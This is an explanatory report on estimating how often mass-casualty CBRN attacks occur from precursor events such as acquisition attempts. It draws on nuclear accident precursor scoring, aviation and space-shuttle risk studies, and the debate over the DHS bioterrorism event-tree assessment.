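# Inferring rates of mass-casualty attacks from acquisition attempts and other precursor events

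## Why analysts count attempts when attacks are rare

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons could in principle let a small group kill thousands of people. Governments that pay for defences against such an attack want to know how often to expect one. Dividing the number of past attacks by the number of years doesn't give a reliable rate, because there have been almost none on this scale. CBRN attacks by violent non-state groups and individuals caused 546 documented deaths from 1990 to 2024, according to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a summary of the databases at the University of Maryland. But the same databases include hundreds of abandoned plots, attempts to acquire material and small attacks.

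Analysts therefore estimate the rate of attacks from the more common events that precede them. They estimate how often somebody starts an attempt and how likely an attempt that has reached one step is to reach the next, then multiply these estimates. Nuclear and aviation safety specialists have long studied near-accidents for much the same reason. As Tamuz (2004) put it in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, they have few accidents from which to learn.

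### What an empty record supports

*Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) points out that standard statistical procedures give an estimate of zero for anything that has not yet happened. Defence planners would not accept that figure. A common alternative is the "rule of three", which uses 3/n as the approximate upper 95% confidence bound on an event's probability after n independent trials without it. Thirty-five years without an attack would give an upper bound of 3/35, or about 8.6% a year, so the true rate could be anything from almost zero to one attack every twelve years.

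A Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the data, can do better, but only if the prior is good, because the estimate depends mostly on the prior when no events have been recorded. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. Starting from the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives an upper 95% value of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%. With only ten patients, priors that statisticians regard as neutral give upper values from near zero to 24%.

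Precursors are one source of such knowledge. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated the probability that a single vote decides a US presidential election, which has never happened. They multiplied the probability that the voter's state is tied by the probability that a tied state decides the national result. They estimated both factors from election forecasts built on past results, polls and economic data, and got about 1 in 10 million for a close election such as that of 1992. Gelman (2005), in a later piece with the same title, suggested using this approach for rare events in general, by measuring a common precursor and then using a model to estimate the probability of the event from it.

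Jim Hammitt, then director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, was sceptical. He argued that if the process is well understood, zero successes is conceptually no different from any other number, and one can compute an interval as usual. Gelman answered that zero ties in fifty elections would give a simple Bayesian estimate of 1 in 52, and that he would rather use the chance of a state coming within 10,000 votes of a tie. Hammitt is right about the arithmetic, but his condition that the process be well understood is demanding. Terrorism does not look much like a series of identical trials, because the people, weapons and defences keep changing.

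A rival method extrapolates from the sizes of smaller terrorist attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities*, used it to estimate an 11–35% probability of at least one attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 at some point since 1968. The method needs no theory of how an attack comes about, but it therefore can't use evidence such as a failed production run or a purchase that police stopped. It also can't estimate what would happen if one step became easier.

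### The terms and the formula

*Mass-casualty attack* has no agreed threshold. Researchers have used thresholds of 25 and 100 casualties, and some count only deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, considers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. The choice affects how common such attacks appear, as *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks* shows for terrorism in general. It matters a good deal for CBRN weapons, where a threshold that counts injuries will include attacks that a threshold of 100 deaths excludes, because the injured far outnumber the dead. Binder reports 546 killed and at least 5,845 injured.

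A *precursor* is an observed event that completes some but not all of the steps to a mass-casualty attack. For example, a group might buy equipment before police arrest its members, or release an agent that turns out to be harmless. This definition is close to one in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), in which Corcoran, a nuclear-safety consultant, describes a precursor as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of something worse. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) mentions specialists who use the word more broadly, to include shifts in an organisation's culture or large events outside it, but settles on events in the accident chain itself. The narrow sense suits counting because it excludes conditions such as resentment of a government, which may make attacks more likely but which an analyst cannot place at a particular point in a particular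 plot.

The *stages* are intent, acquisition, production, use and mass casualties. A *conversion rate* is the probability that an actor who has completed one stage completes the next. The *attempt rate* is the number of efforts per year that reach a stated early stage, whether or not anybody detects them. A *programme* is a group's sustained effort to obtain one class of weapon, and it may contain many attempts, so counting programmes can give a much lower total than counting attempts. For 1998, Binder counts 22 events that the Chinese government reported as the work of a single group. Those might be one programme or 22 attempts, but the attempts would hardly be independent, since the same group was behind them all.

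If an attempt means an effort that gets as far as acquisition, the formula is:

attack rate = attempt rate × P(production, given acquisition) × P(use, given production) × P(mass casualties, given use)

In an invented example, ten efforts a year reach acquisition, 30% of those produce a weapon, 20% of the producers use it, and 5% of the uses cause mass casualties. That gives 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03 attacks a year, or one in about 33 years on average. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a given decade is about 26%.

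| Stage reached | Conversion rate from the stage before | Events per year | Events expected in 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | (starting point) | 10 | 350 |
| Production | 0.3 | 3 | 105 |
| Use | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Mass casualties | 0.05 | 0.03 | about 1 |

Each rate has to be conditional on the stages before it. If an analyst calculates the rate of use by dividing uses by all attempts, instead of by successful productions, they count the difficulty of production twice. The rate of use becomes 0.06 instead of 0.2, and the estimate drops to 0.009 attacks a year, or one in 111 years.

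A subtler mistake is to take the rate for a later stage from the wrong population. Groups that succeed in producing a weapon are probably richer and more competent than those that fail, so a typical group's behavior may be a poor guide to what they would do with it. Gelman and colleagues faced the same problem with Utah, a strongly Republican state. If Utah were tied, the Democrats would presumably have won most of the country, so the tie would be very unlikely to decide the election. Forecasting each state separately would miss this, so they insisted on a joint forecast.

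### What the early counts buy

Suppose the invented rates hold for 35 years and no mass-casualty attack occurs. The chance of this is about one in three. The analyst still has 350 attempts, 105 productions and 21 uses, which are enough to estimate three rates with reasonable precision if the events are independent and the record is complete. The standard error is about 5% of the attempt rate, 8% of the share of attempts that lead to production, and 20% of the share of productions that lead to use.

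The last conversion rate, from use to mass casualties, can only be bounded. None of the 21 uses caused mass casualties, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/21, or about 0.14. Multiplying this by the earlier rates gives an upper bound on the attack rate of 0.086 a year. The analyst could have reached the same bound without any precursor data by applying the rule of three to 35 years without an attack, which gives 3/35.

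When every factor comes from the same record, the intermediate counts cancel, leaving attacks divided by years. Splitting the path into stages therefore does not by itself add information about the overall rate.

The estimate improves when an analyst can add evidence about a late stage from outside the record of attacks. For example, accidental releases and state weapons programmes both bear on how often using a weapon would kill many people. In the voting example, the forecasting model provided this outside evidence. Statisticians have proposed several ways of combining precursor data with sparse accident data. Bier and Yi (1995) compared them using simulations in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*.

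Counting each stage also reveals changes sooner. If attempts doubled from ten to twenty a year, an analyst with a full record would probably notice within a year or two. The attack rate would also double, from 0.03 to 0.06 a year, but an analyst counting only attacks would need more than a century to be reasonably sure of it. Counting stages also helps to show why attacks are rare. Few people may try, or many may try and fail, and the two call for different defences. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which helps to explain why few people attempt it. A record of failures can begin to test that explanation, which a count of attacks cannot do. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

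None of this narrows the last rate, and uncertainty in that rate carries over to the estimated attack rate. If its true value in the example could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.15, the attack rate could be anywhere from one attack every 333 years to one every 11, no matter how carefully analysts count the purchases.

It is better to carry the whole range of each rate through the multiplication than to choose a pessimistic value for every factor. Winkler and colleagues advise against using pessimistic values, and the experience of one of them, Smith, shows how they can mislead. His newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's cautious upper bound for the false-positive rate made the chance that she was ill 1.8%, while using the average of the full distribution made it 5.3%, so the cautious input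 gave the less cautious answer. In a chain of conversion rates, pessimistic values at least all bias the result in the same direction, but their errors compound, so a product of several upper 95% bounds is far more extreme than an upper 95% bound on the product.

A more basic objection is that nobody can check the result. *Rare Events* (2009), a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, accepts that a rare attack follows a chain of developments that are each more likely than the attack itself. But it argues that a predictive model of events that have not occurred is impossible to validate, and that no one should rely on an unvalidated model. It recommends working on smaller, well-defined pieces that people can test. The early conversion rates can be tested this way but the final attack rate cannot, so an analyst who takes JASON seriously should state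 it conditionally, as in "if one use in twenty causes mass casualties, then the attack rate is 0.03."

At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mathematical Foundations for Anticipating Rare Events* (2022), the information theorist Alon Orlitsky argued that no probability can be derived mathematically for a single event that either happens or does not, such as a nuclear war next year. He pointed to two eminent computer scientists who could not agree on the probability of such an event. Their disagreement seems weak evidence that deriving one is impossible, but it does suggest that data constrain an estimate very little when no part of the estimate is based on observed events.

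### The same attempt in both factors

Analysts have some choice in what they count as an attempt. A looser definition includes more events, which raises the attempt rate. Most of the extra events are early and feeble, so a smaller share of attempts ends in an attack. These two effects cancel when the rate and the share are multiplied, as long as both use the same definition.

Binder's counts show why the attempt rate and the conversion rate need to use the same definition of an attempt. Fatal attacks stand in here for mass-casualty attacks, to provide enough cases to count. The main database holds 593 events of all kinds over 35 calendar years, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks and 65 are known to have been fatal. If every event counts as an attempt, there are 16.9 attempts a year and 11% of them kill someone. If only attacks and attempted attacks count, there are 8.1 a year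 and 23% kill someone. Both definitions give about 1.9 fatal attacks a year. Combining the attempt rate from the broader definition with the conversion rate from the narrower one gives 3.9 a year, about twice the true rate, and the opposite combination gives 0.9, less than half of it.

Analysts can easily mix different definitions of an attempt, because the attempt rate and the conversion rate often come from different sources. An analyst might take the attempt rate from a database that includes vague plots and the conversion rate from case studies of groups that got as far as a laboratory. With real mass-casualty attacks, there is no true count that would reveal the error.

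Undetected plots raise the same difficulty. Suppose that in the invented example another ten efforts a year reach acquisition and then end unnoticed. The true attempt rate is then 20 a year, but the true first conversion rate is 0.15, so the attack rate stays at 0.03. Correcting only the attempt rate would wrongly double the estimated attack rate.

A count of attempts can be multiplied by a conversion rate only if both cover the same kinds of actor and weapon, as well as the same stage. Righetti's model concerns individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic with a transmissible pathogen. About 77% of the events in Binder's database involve a chemical agent, and insurgent armies were responsible for many of them. Multiplying a conversion rate from that database by the number of lone individuals who try to make a virus would give a figure that doesn't apply to any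 real group of actors.

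## How nuclear regulators and aviation analysts use near-accidents

Nuclear regulators can match their counts to their probabilities more easily than terrorism analysts can, because they know how many reactors there are and how long each has run, and the law requires operators to report failures. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used these reports to estimate how close each event came to a serious accident. Aviation and spaceflight analysts do similar work with less complete records.

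### How the NRC scores an event

The approach grew out of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which estimated the probability of a reactor accident by tracing the chains of failures that could cause one. In 1978, a committee that reviewed the study recommended that analysts apply the same method to precursors when they occurred, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). In March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, a relief valve stuck open, and the core suffered severe damage. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer.

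The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage from the Davis-Besse event at about 1 in 1,000.

Plant operators must report any failure of a safety function and any departure from the conditions of their licence. Sattison says operators almost always comply, because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Specialists at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of power from the grid or the failure of an emergency pump, and eliminate about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst then examines the rest, and can often dismiss an event with a simple worst-case calculation.

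The analyst runs each remaining event through the NRC's risk model of the plant where it happened. The model starts from an *initiating event*, such as a loss of grid power, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The analyst marks any equipment that failed in the event as failed and leaves everything else at its normal probability of failure, even if it worked on the day. Adding up the probabilities of the branches that end in a damaged core gives the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core, given what had already failed. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found a substitute in time. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment.

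In an invented example, a plant loses grid power and has two emergency diesel generators. Each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the other, and if both fail there is a 10% chance that the crew won't restore power in time. If both generators start, the conditional probability is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. If one fails, the analyst replaces its 0.05 with 1, and the result rises to 1 in 200. A real analysis would probably give a higher figure, because whatever disabled one generator may also have affected the other.

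Many reports describe a fault without an initiating event, such as a generator that fails a routine test. In these cases the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault can last for months, as at the Catawba plant, where a faulty fan controller compromised one generator for 274 days.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or higher. For initiating events, the minimum score is higher at plants where a lasting loss of feedwater or of the normal means of removing heat would by itself score above 1 in a million. An event at one plant can therefore be left out even though it scores higher than an event that counts at another. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a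 million and didn't count, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. That July, a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant did count, with a score of 4 in a million.

Operators filed 165 reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Screening left 24, and nine of those proved to be precursors. The NRC found a tenth precursor that had no report, so even legally required reporting doesn't capture everything. The 74 precursors in 2015–2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The last significant precursor on the NRC's list was the badly degraded reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC also told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 qualified as an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors.

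### Adding up the scores

The scores can also yield an estimate of how often reactors suffer core damage:

core-damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional core damage probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the expected number of accidents is the number of times each dangerous condition arises multiplied by the chance that it leads to core damage, summed over all conditions. Analysts can observe the conditions and take the chances from the model.

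Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, made the programme's first estimate of the frequency of severe core damage. They selected 169 precursors from about 19,400 reports for 1969–1979 and put the frequency at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), rescored the most important events and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memo from the NRC's director of research, compares the two sets of scores over the 432 reactor-years that the 1982 study covered.

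| Event | Score in the 1982 study | Score from INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Other significant initiating events, combined | about 0.17 | about 0.022 |
| Sum | about 1.81 | about 0.30 |
| Sum ÷ 432 reactor-years | about 0.0042 | about 0.0007 |

The 1982 scores imply about one damaged core every 240 reactor-years and INPO's imply one every 1,500, a difference of a factor of about six. Minogue's full totals are slightly higher because he adds an allowance for losses of feedwater that operators did not have to report. He suspected that INPO had arrived at a factor of thirty by leaving out Three Mile Island. The table supports this, since without that row the sums are about 0.81 and 0.026, which differ by a factor of about 31.

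Much of the dispute was about what operators would have done next. The Browns Ferry fire started when an engineer used a candle to check for air leaks. It disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems, but the crew kept the core cool with other pumps. INPO judged this sort of improvisation more likely to work, and its score for the fire is about a hundred times lower. The record can't show who was right, because there was only one such fire and the crew succeeded.

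INPO arrived at its 0.27 for Three Mile Island differently, by spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience in several countries without searching the additional years for precursors. This is the same mistake as taking an attempt rate from one population and a conversion rate from another. INPO also allowed for improvements that plants made after the accident. That would be reasonable in a forecast, but Minarick and Kukielka were estimating the rate for 1969–1979.

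The 1982 scores also had faults. The company that ran the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood the reactor's cooling systems, and correcting the error cut one event's score from 1.8% to about 0.012%. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimated accident frequency. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, asked in the preface whether anyone could say if an accident of that type was likely once every 4 years or once every 100. He thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

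Even a correct sum gives only the average risk for the whole fleet. Minogue warns that a few dangerous reactors could account for most of that risk, in which case the average would understate the risk at those reactors and overstate it at the others.

### Why the sum can overcount

The 1982 study acknowledged that its method might overstate the frequency by as much as a factor of three, and some reviewers within the NRC thought the overcounting could be considerably worse. A simple case shows how a factor of three can arise. Suppose an accident requires an initiating event followed by the failure of two safety systems, A and B, each of which fails one time in ten. Out of 1,000 initiating events, A will work in about 900, A will fail but B will work in another 90, and both will fail in the last 10, so the true number of accidents is 10.

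The NRC's method scores each of the 900 events in which nothing failed at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which adds up to 9. The 90 in which A failed get 0.1 each, which also adds up to 9. The 10 accidents get 1 each. The total is 28, almost three times the true number of accidents.

Any one of three calculations would have given the right answer of 10 accidents: multiplying the 1,000 initiating events by 0.01, multiplying the 100 failures of A by 0.1, or counting the accidents themselves. The sum of scores is too high because it nearly adds all three results together. A terrorism analyst would make the same mistake by adding the attacks expected from failed purchases to those expected from failed production runs and harmless releases.

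To avoid overcounting, analysts need to decide in advance which part of a sequence to take from the record and which to take from the model. Staff in the NRC's reactor regulation office proposed splitting each precursor this way, into the part that happened and the failures that could have followed. An analyst who instead looks at each event first and then credits it with however far it got will overcount again. Scoring Three Mile Island as 1 overcounts in this way because, as Wheatley and colleagues point out, the relief valve could have closed, so a damaged core was only one possible result of the conditions that day.

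Faults found in tests create another kind of double counting. Analysts score a broken pump for the initiating events that might have occurred while it was out of order, but the initiating events that did occur already have their own scores in the record. Minogue therefore argues that the sum should include only precursors with an initiating event.

Statisticians haven't agreed on a single correction. According to Minogue, the risk analysts Apostolakis and Mosleh used the summing approach before the NRC did. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards found that none of the suggested alternatives was clearly right. Bier (1993) took up the problem a decade later in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data in Estimating*, before the simulations she ran with Yi. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) proposed a Bayesian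 method that also treats the settings of the prior as uncertain, and applied it to the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident.

The sum can also be too low. Screening may miss precursors, and the model will omit any sequence that nobody has imagined. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add a missing sequence only after part of it has happened.

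Sattison estimates a core-damage frequency of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years for 1980–1981, less than a tenth of the 1982 study's lowest figure of 1.7 per 1,000. Later experience provides a rough check on both figures. The US fleet, which now has 95 reactors according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, has run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1980 without another damaged core. If the frequency had stayed at 1.7 per 1,000, the chance of that record would be about 1 in 900. At 1.6 per 10,000, it would be slightly better than even.

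So either the risk fell a great deal after Three Mile Island, or the first estimate was much too high, or both. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a hundredfold fall and attribute it to changes the NRC required after the accident. Sattison is more cautious about trends, because the programme changed its screening rules and models so often that successive reports are hard to compare.

### Aircraft and the space shuttle

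Airlines learn about near-accidents from crew and mechanic reports and from routine flight recordings. The recordings catch events that nobody reports, but only those that show up in the measurements. Maintenance records are another source. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a study of one of the most common aircraft in a major airline's fleet. Rare maintenance errors sometimes caused the flaps and slats on the leading edge of the wing to drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical moment. Paté-Cornell and her students calculated the probability that it would happen during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

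Analysts who use voluntary reports have to correct for unreported events, which the NRC can mostly avoid. Paté-Cornell gives an example from medicine, in which her group used anonymous reports by Australian anaesthetists to estimate the risk to healthy patients. Of the first 1,000 reports, 80 concerned a disconnected breathing circuit. The group assumed that anaesthetists reported 10% of such events, which gave a probability of 7.2 per 10,000 operations. If they actually reported 5%, the true probability would be twice as high. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (2004) notes that reporting rates can also vary for reasons unrelated to risk, including how easy it is to file a report. The number of reports may therefore rise without any increase in risk.

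The best-known precursor study in spaceflight concerned the tiles that protected NASA's space shuttles from the heat of re-entry. After the shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck estimated the risk that damaged tiles would destroy another shuttle. They overlaid NASA's maps of the debris damage from each of the first 33 flights, found a cluster of hits under the right wing, and traced it to insulating foam coming off the external fuel tank. They also learned that maintenance workers had found a few tiles with very weak bonds. These tiles could pass the standard pull test, but a large piece of debris, or perhaps even ordinary vibration, might dislodge them.

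Their model combined four factors for each tile:

- how often debris struck that part of the surface
- whether the airflow around a missing tile would pull off its neighbours
- how hot the exposed aluminium would get
- which systems lay underneath

They estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of losing the shuttle and crew because of the tiles. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of this risk, and NASA used their map of the most critical tiles to decide which to inspect first.

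NASA thought the estimate was too high, because flights had continued without tile losses, and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that the contractor had chosen the wrong precursor, since lost tiles were too rare to give a stable estimate. Weak bonds were further from the accident but common enough to count. An analyst who uses them has to rely more on the model for the remaining steps, but an estimate that triples after two events isn't very reliable either.

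In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after debris struck its left wing during launch. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had warned NASA in 1990 about foam from the tank, but the debris seems to have first hit the reinforced carbon on the edge of the wing, which their study had mostly left out. The accident supports their choice of precursor more than their estimate of the risk. If the risk was 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of at least one accident in the 80 flights after the first 33 was about 8%. If it was 1 in 3,000, the chance was about 3%, so a single loss does little to distinguish between the two rates.

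### When minor incidents predict major accidents

Even if weak bonds are more useful than lost tiles, counting still more minor incidents may not help. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed that for every industrial accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion, which follows only if both have the same causes.

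The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, is a standard counterexample to the idea that fewer minor accidents mean a lower risk of major ones. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. But most refinery injuries come from accidents such as falls and strained backs, and preventing those does little to stop a tower from overflowing with flammable liquid.

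A count of precursors can mislead even when every event in it could lead to the same accident, as the NRC's figures show. Minogue reports that precursors were about as frequent per plant-year in 1980–1981 as in 1969–1979, although the estimated frequency of core damage had fallen by around 90%. In the decade to 2024, two losses of grid power contributed about 65% of the total risk from all 74 precursors, according to Hunter. If the other 72 had doubled in number, the count would have almost doubled, but the total risk would have risen by only about 35%. For this reason, the NRC tracks the total risk alongside the count.

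Weighting the events doesn't help with a cause that is missing from the record. In 2011 a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Even careful scoring of stuck valves and failed pumps at other plants would have revealed very little about the danger of a tsunami. Wheatley and colleagues accept that their estimates may not fully capture accidents like this. The same tsunami flooded the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, which kept one of its four external power lines and avoided core damage. If a near-accident like Daini's had happened a few years earlier, it would have been much better evidence of the risk at Daiichi than hundreds of ordinary equipment faults.

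## What changes when the event is planned by an adversary

The main objection to using the accident method for terrorism is that terrorists, unlike a tsunami approaching a power plant's sea wall, can change their plans when they see a defence. A simpler difficulty is that terrorism analysts lack much of the data the method needs.

### Matching the parts

Most parts of the method have a rough counterpart in terrorism.

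| Accident method | Counterpart in terrorism | What analysts lack |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event, such as a loss of grid power | Somebody forms the intent to attack and starts an attempt | Any duty to report it |
| Safety systems | Technical difficulty and interdiction | Failure rates from many similar cases |
| Risk model of the plant | Attack pathway from intent to mass casualties | A design to copy and results to check against |
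| Reactor-years | Groups and individuals who might try, multiplied by years | A count of them |
| Conditional core damage probability | Chance that a plot would have caused mass casualties if nobody had stopped it | A validated model to calculate it |

The plant model is the hardest part to replace. Engineers build it from the plant's drawings and can check parts of it by testing equipment. A model of an attack pathway lists the steps an analyst thinks a group would have to take, but the group may find others. Hardly any groups have completed the whole pathway, so analysts have few results to compare with the pathway model.

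There is also no fixed population at risk. Nobody knows how many groups or individuals might one day try to obtain a CBRN weapon, so analysts can state only the number of attempts per year. If that number rises, they can't easily tell whether more groups exist or the same groups have become more interested.

Nuclear analysts also know how often pumps and valves fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a "massive expansion" of data on components and human reliability since the early studies. The contrast with terrorism is weaker for the rarest events. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events* (2007) takes the frequency of a large pipe break at a boiling-water reactor from a panel of experts. But those experts could draw on the service history of pipes, while an expert on terrorism has only a few serious programmes to draw on.

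Barriers to terrorism also affect each other more than the barriers in a safety system are supposed to. For example, a group whose first production run fails can try again, but the longer effort gives the police more time to find the group.

### Haimes's common framework

In *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts* (2004), Haimes, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, proposed treating accident precursors and preparations for an attack alike. He describes a system by its *state variables*, the quantities that determine its condition, such as temperature and blood pressure in a patient. He defines a vulnerability as a state in which the system can be harmed, and a threat as an initiating event or, in terrorism, an intent to cause harm. Risk arises when a system faces a threat to which it is vulnerable.

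He uses the framework to suggest what intelligence agencies should watch: people connected with possible targets, methods of attack, features of the targets, and the wider environment, including terrorists' money and skills. This helps agencies decide which precursors to look for, but doesn't assign a probability to any of them.

Haimes works through only one attack, a computer intrusion at the water utility of a town of 10,000 people, with a disgruntled employee standing in for a terrorist network. A single expert judged how likely the intruder was to get past each protection. From these judgements Haimes calculated that the worst 1% of outcomes would cut the water flow by an average of 99.5%. He then compared several improvements by their cost and the loss that would remain.

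Haimes starts his calculation from an intrusion that has already happened and does not estimate how often intrusions occur, so he has no attack rate. He acknowledges that the model relies on expert opinion, that his assumption about how damage is distributed needs more work, and that the model does not fully represent changes during an attack. The last limitation is the most serious for terrorism, since an intruder who fails at one entrance may try another.

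### The government's bioterrorism assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regularly assess the risk of bioterrorism. DHS completed its first assessment, covering 28 biological agents, in 2006. Its contractor, Battelle, adapted event trees, the branching models that nuclear analysts use. In briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to a later reply to its critics, Battelle called the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

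The tree had 17 steps, from the start of an attempt through acquisition, production, transport and attack to detection of the release. Interdiction could occur at four of these steps. A single agent produced more than 35 million paths, about 2.2 million of which had no interdiction.

Battelle first estimated an attempt rate for each of four kinds of group from international historical data and intelligence. Experts supplied probabilities for later branches. Battelle found no role for fault trees, which nuclear analysts use to calculate a system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. The final results gave each agent's share of the total risk, but not the expected number of attacks or deaths per year.

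### The objection

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment. The National Research Council reported in 2008 that the assessment contained mathematical errors and unnecessary complexity. Its more fundamental criticism was that DHS had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. The argument has five steps:

1. Terrorists choose weapons and targets to achieve their aims.
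2. They observe defences and learn from what has worked or failed.
3. When a defence makes one option less attractive, they can switch to another.
4. The probability of each choice therefore depends on the defences and on what the terrorists expect to gain.
5. An estimate based on past choices may be wrong once either of these changes.

The Council's committee concluded that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

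The committee's chapter on alternatives, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, cites the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 as an example of terrorists exploiting a weak point. The bombers checked in the bomb in Malta, where security was minimal, and staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag when it changed planes. The case supports the claim that attackers look for weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence of how often they switch to another when one is removed.

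Blocking one way of acquiring an agent can lead groups to switch to another, whereas repairing one pump in a reactor doesn't normally make the others more likely to fail. In an example from Battelle's slides, an expert assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four acquisition routes. Suppose that every route would succeed and that a new control blocks the most likely one. Acquisitions fall by 40% if the groups that would have used it give up, but don't fall at all if those groups all switch to the remaining routes.

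The objection applies more strongly to intent, the choice of weapon and the choice of target, which are decisions, than to production. Whether a production run works depends partly on how much money and effort the group decides to put in, but the group can't guarantee success. Conversion rates for production can change as groups learn or technology improves, but there is less reason to expect them to change because a stadium has hired more guards.

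In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) applied the argument to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that if the DHS method had been used beforehand, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

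Each plot in a long list should have a small probability, and the total risk can still be large because the analyst adds up the whole list. The main danger is assigning those probabilities without regard to the consequences. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, one of which would kill 3,000 people and the rest ten each. The expected toll of an attack is about 40 deaths if terrorists choose at random, but 3,000 if they can identify the deadliest option and choose it.

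The committee also advised DHS to drop the attempt rate from the tree, calling it a "distracting embellishment". Dropping it makes sense for ranking biological agents, because a factor that multiplies every agent's risk equally doesn't change the ranking. But an analyst needs the attempt rate to estimate how many attacks to expect.

### The defence of event trees

DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored terrorists' reasoning, saying that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered what terrorists wanted and an attack's possible consequences. According to DHS, Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had accepted at a meeting in 2007 that an analyst's estimate could already reflect these considerations. This is a fair answer to the charge that DHS treated terrorists' choices as random, but it doesn't show that the analysts' estimates were good, or that anyone would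 know how to revise them if defences changed.

DHS also commissioned a poll of seven risk specialists. Five agreed that event trees and related methods were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two, Bier and Haimes, had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to add other approaches. The specialists were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports the general method more than DHS's use of it. Even the committee recommended exploring other models "in addition to using event trees", though it said DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until its faults were corrected.

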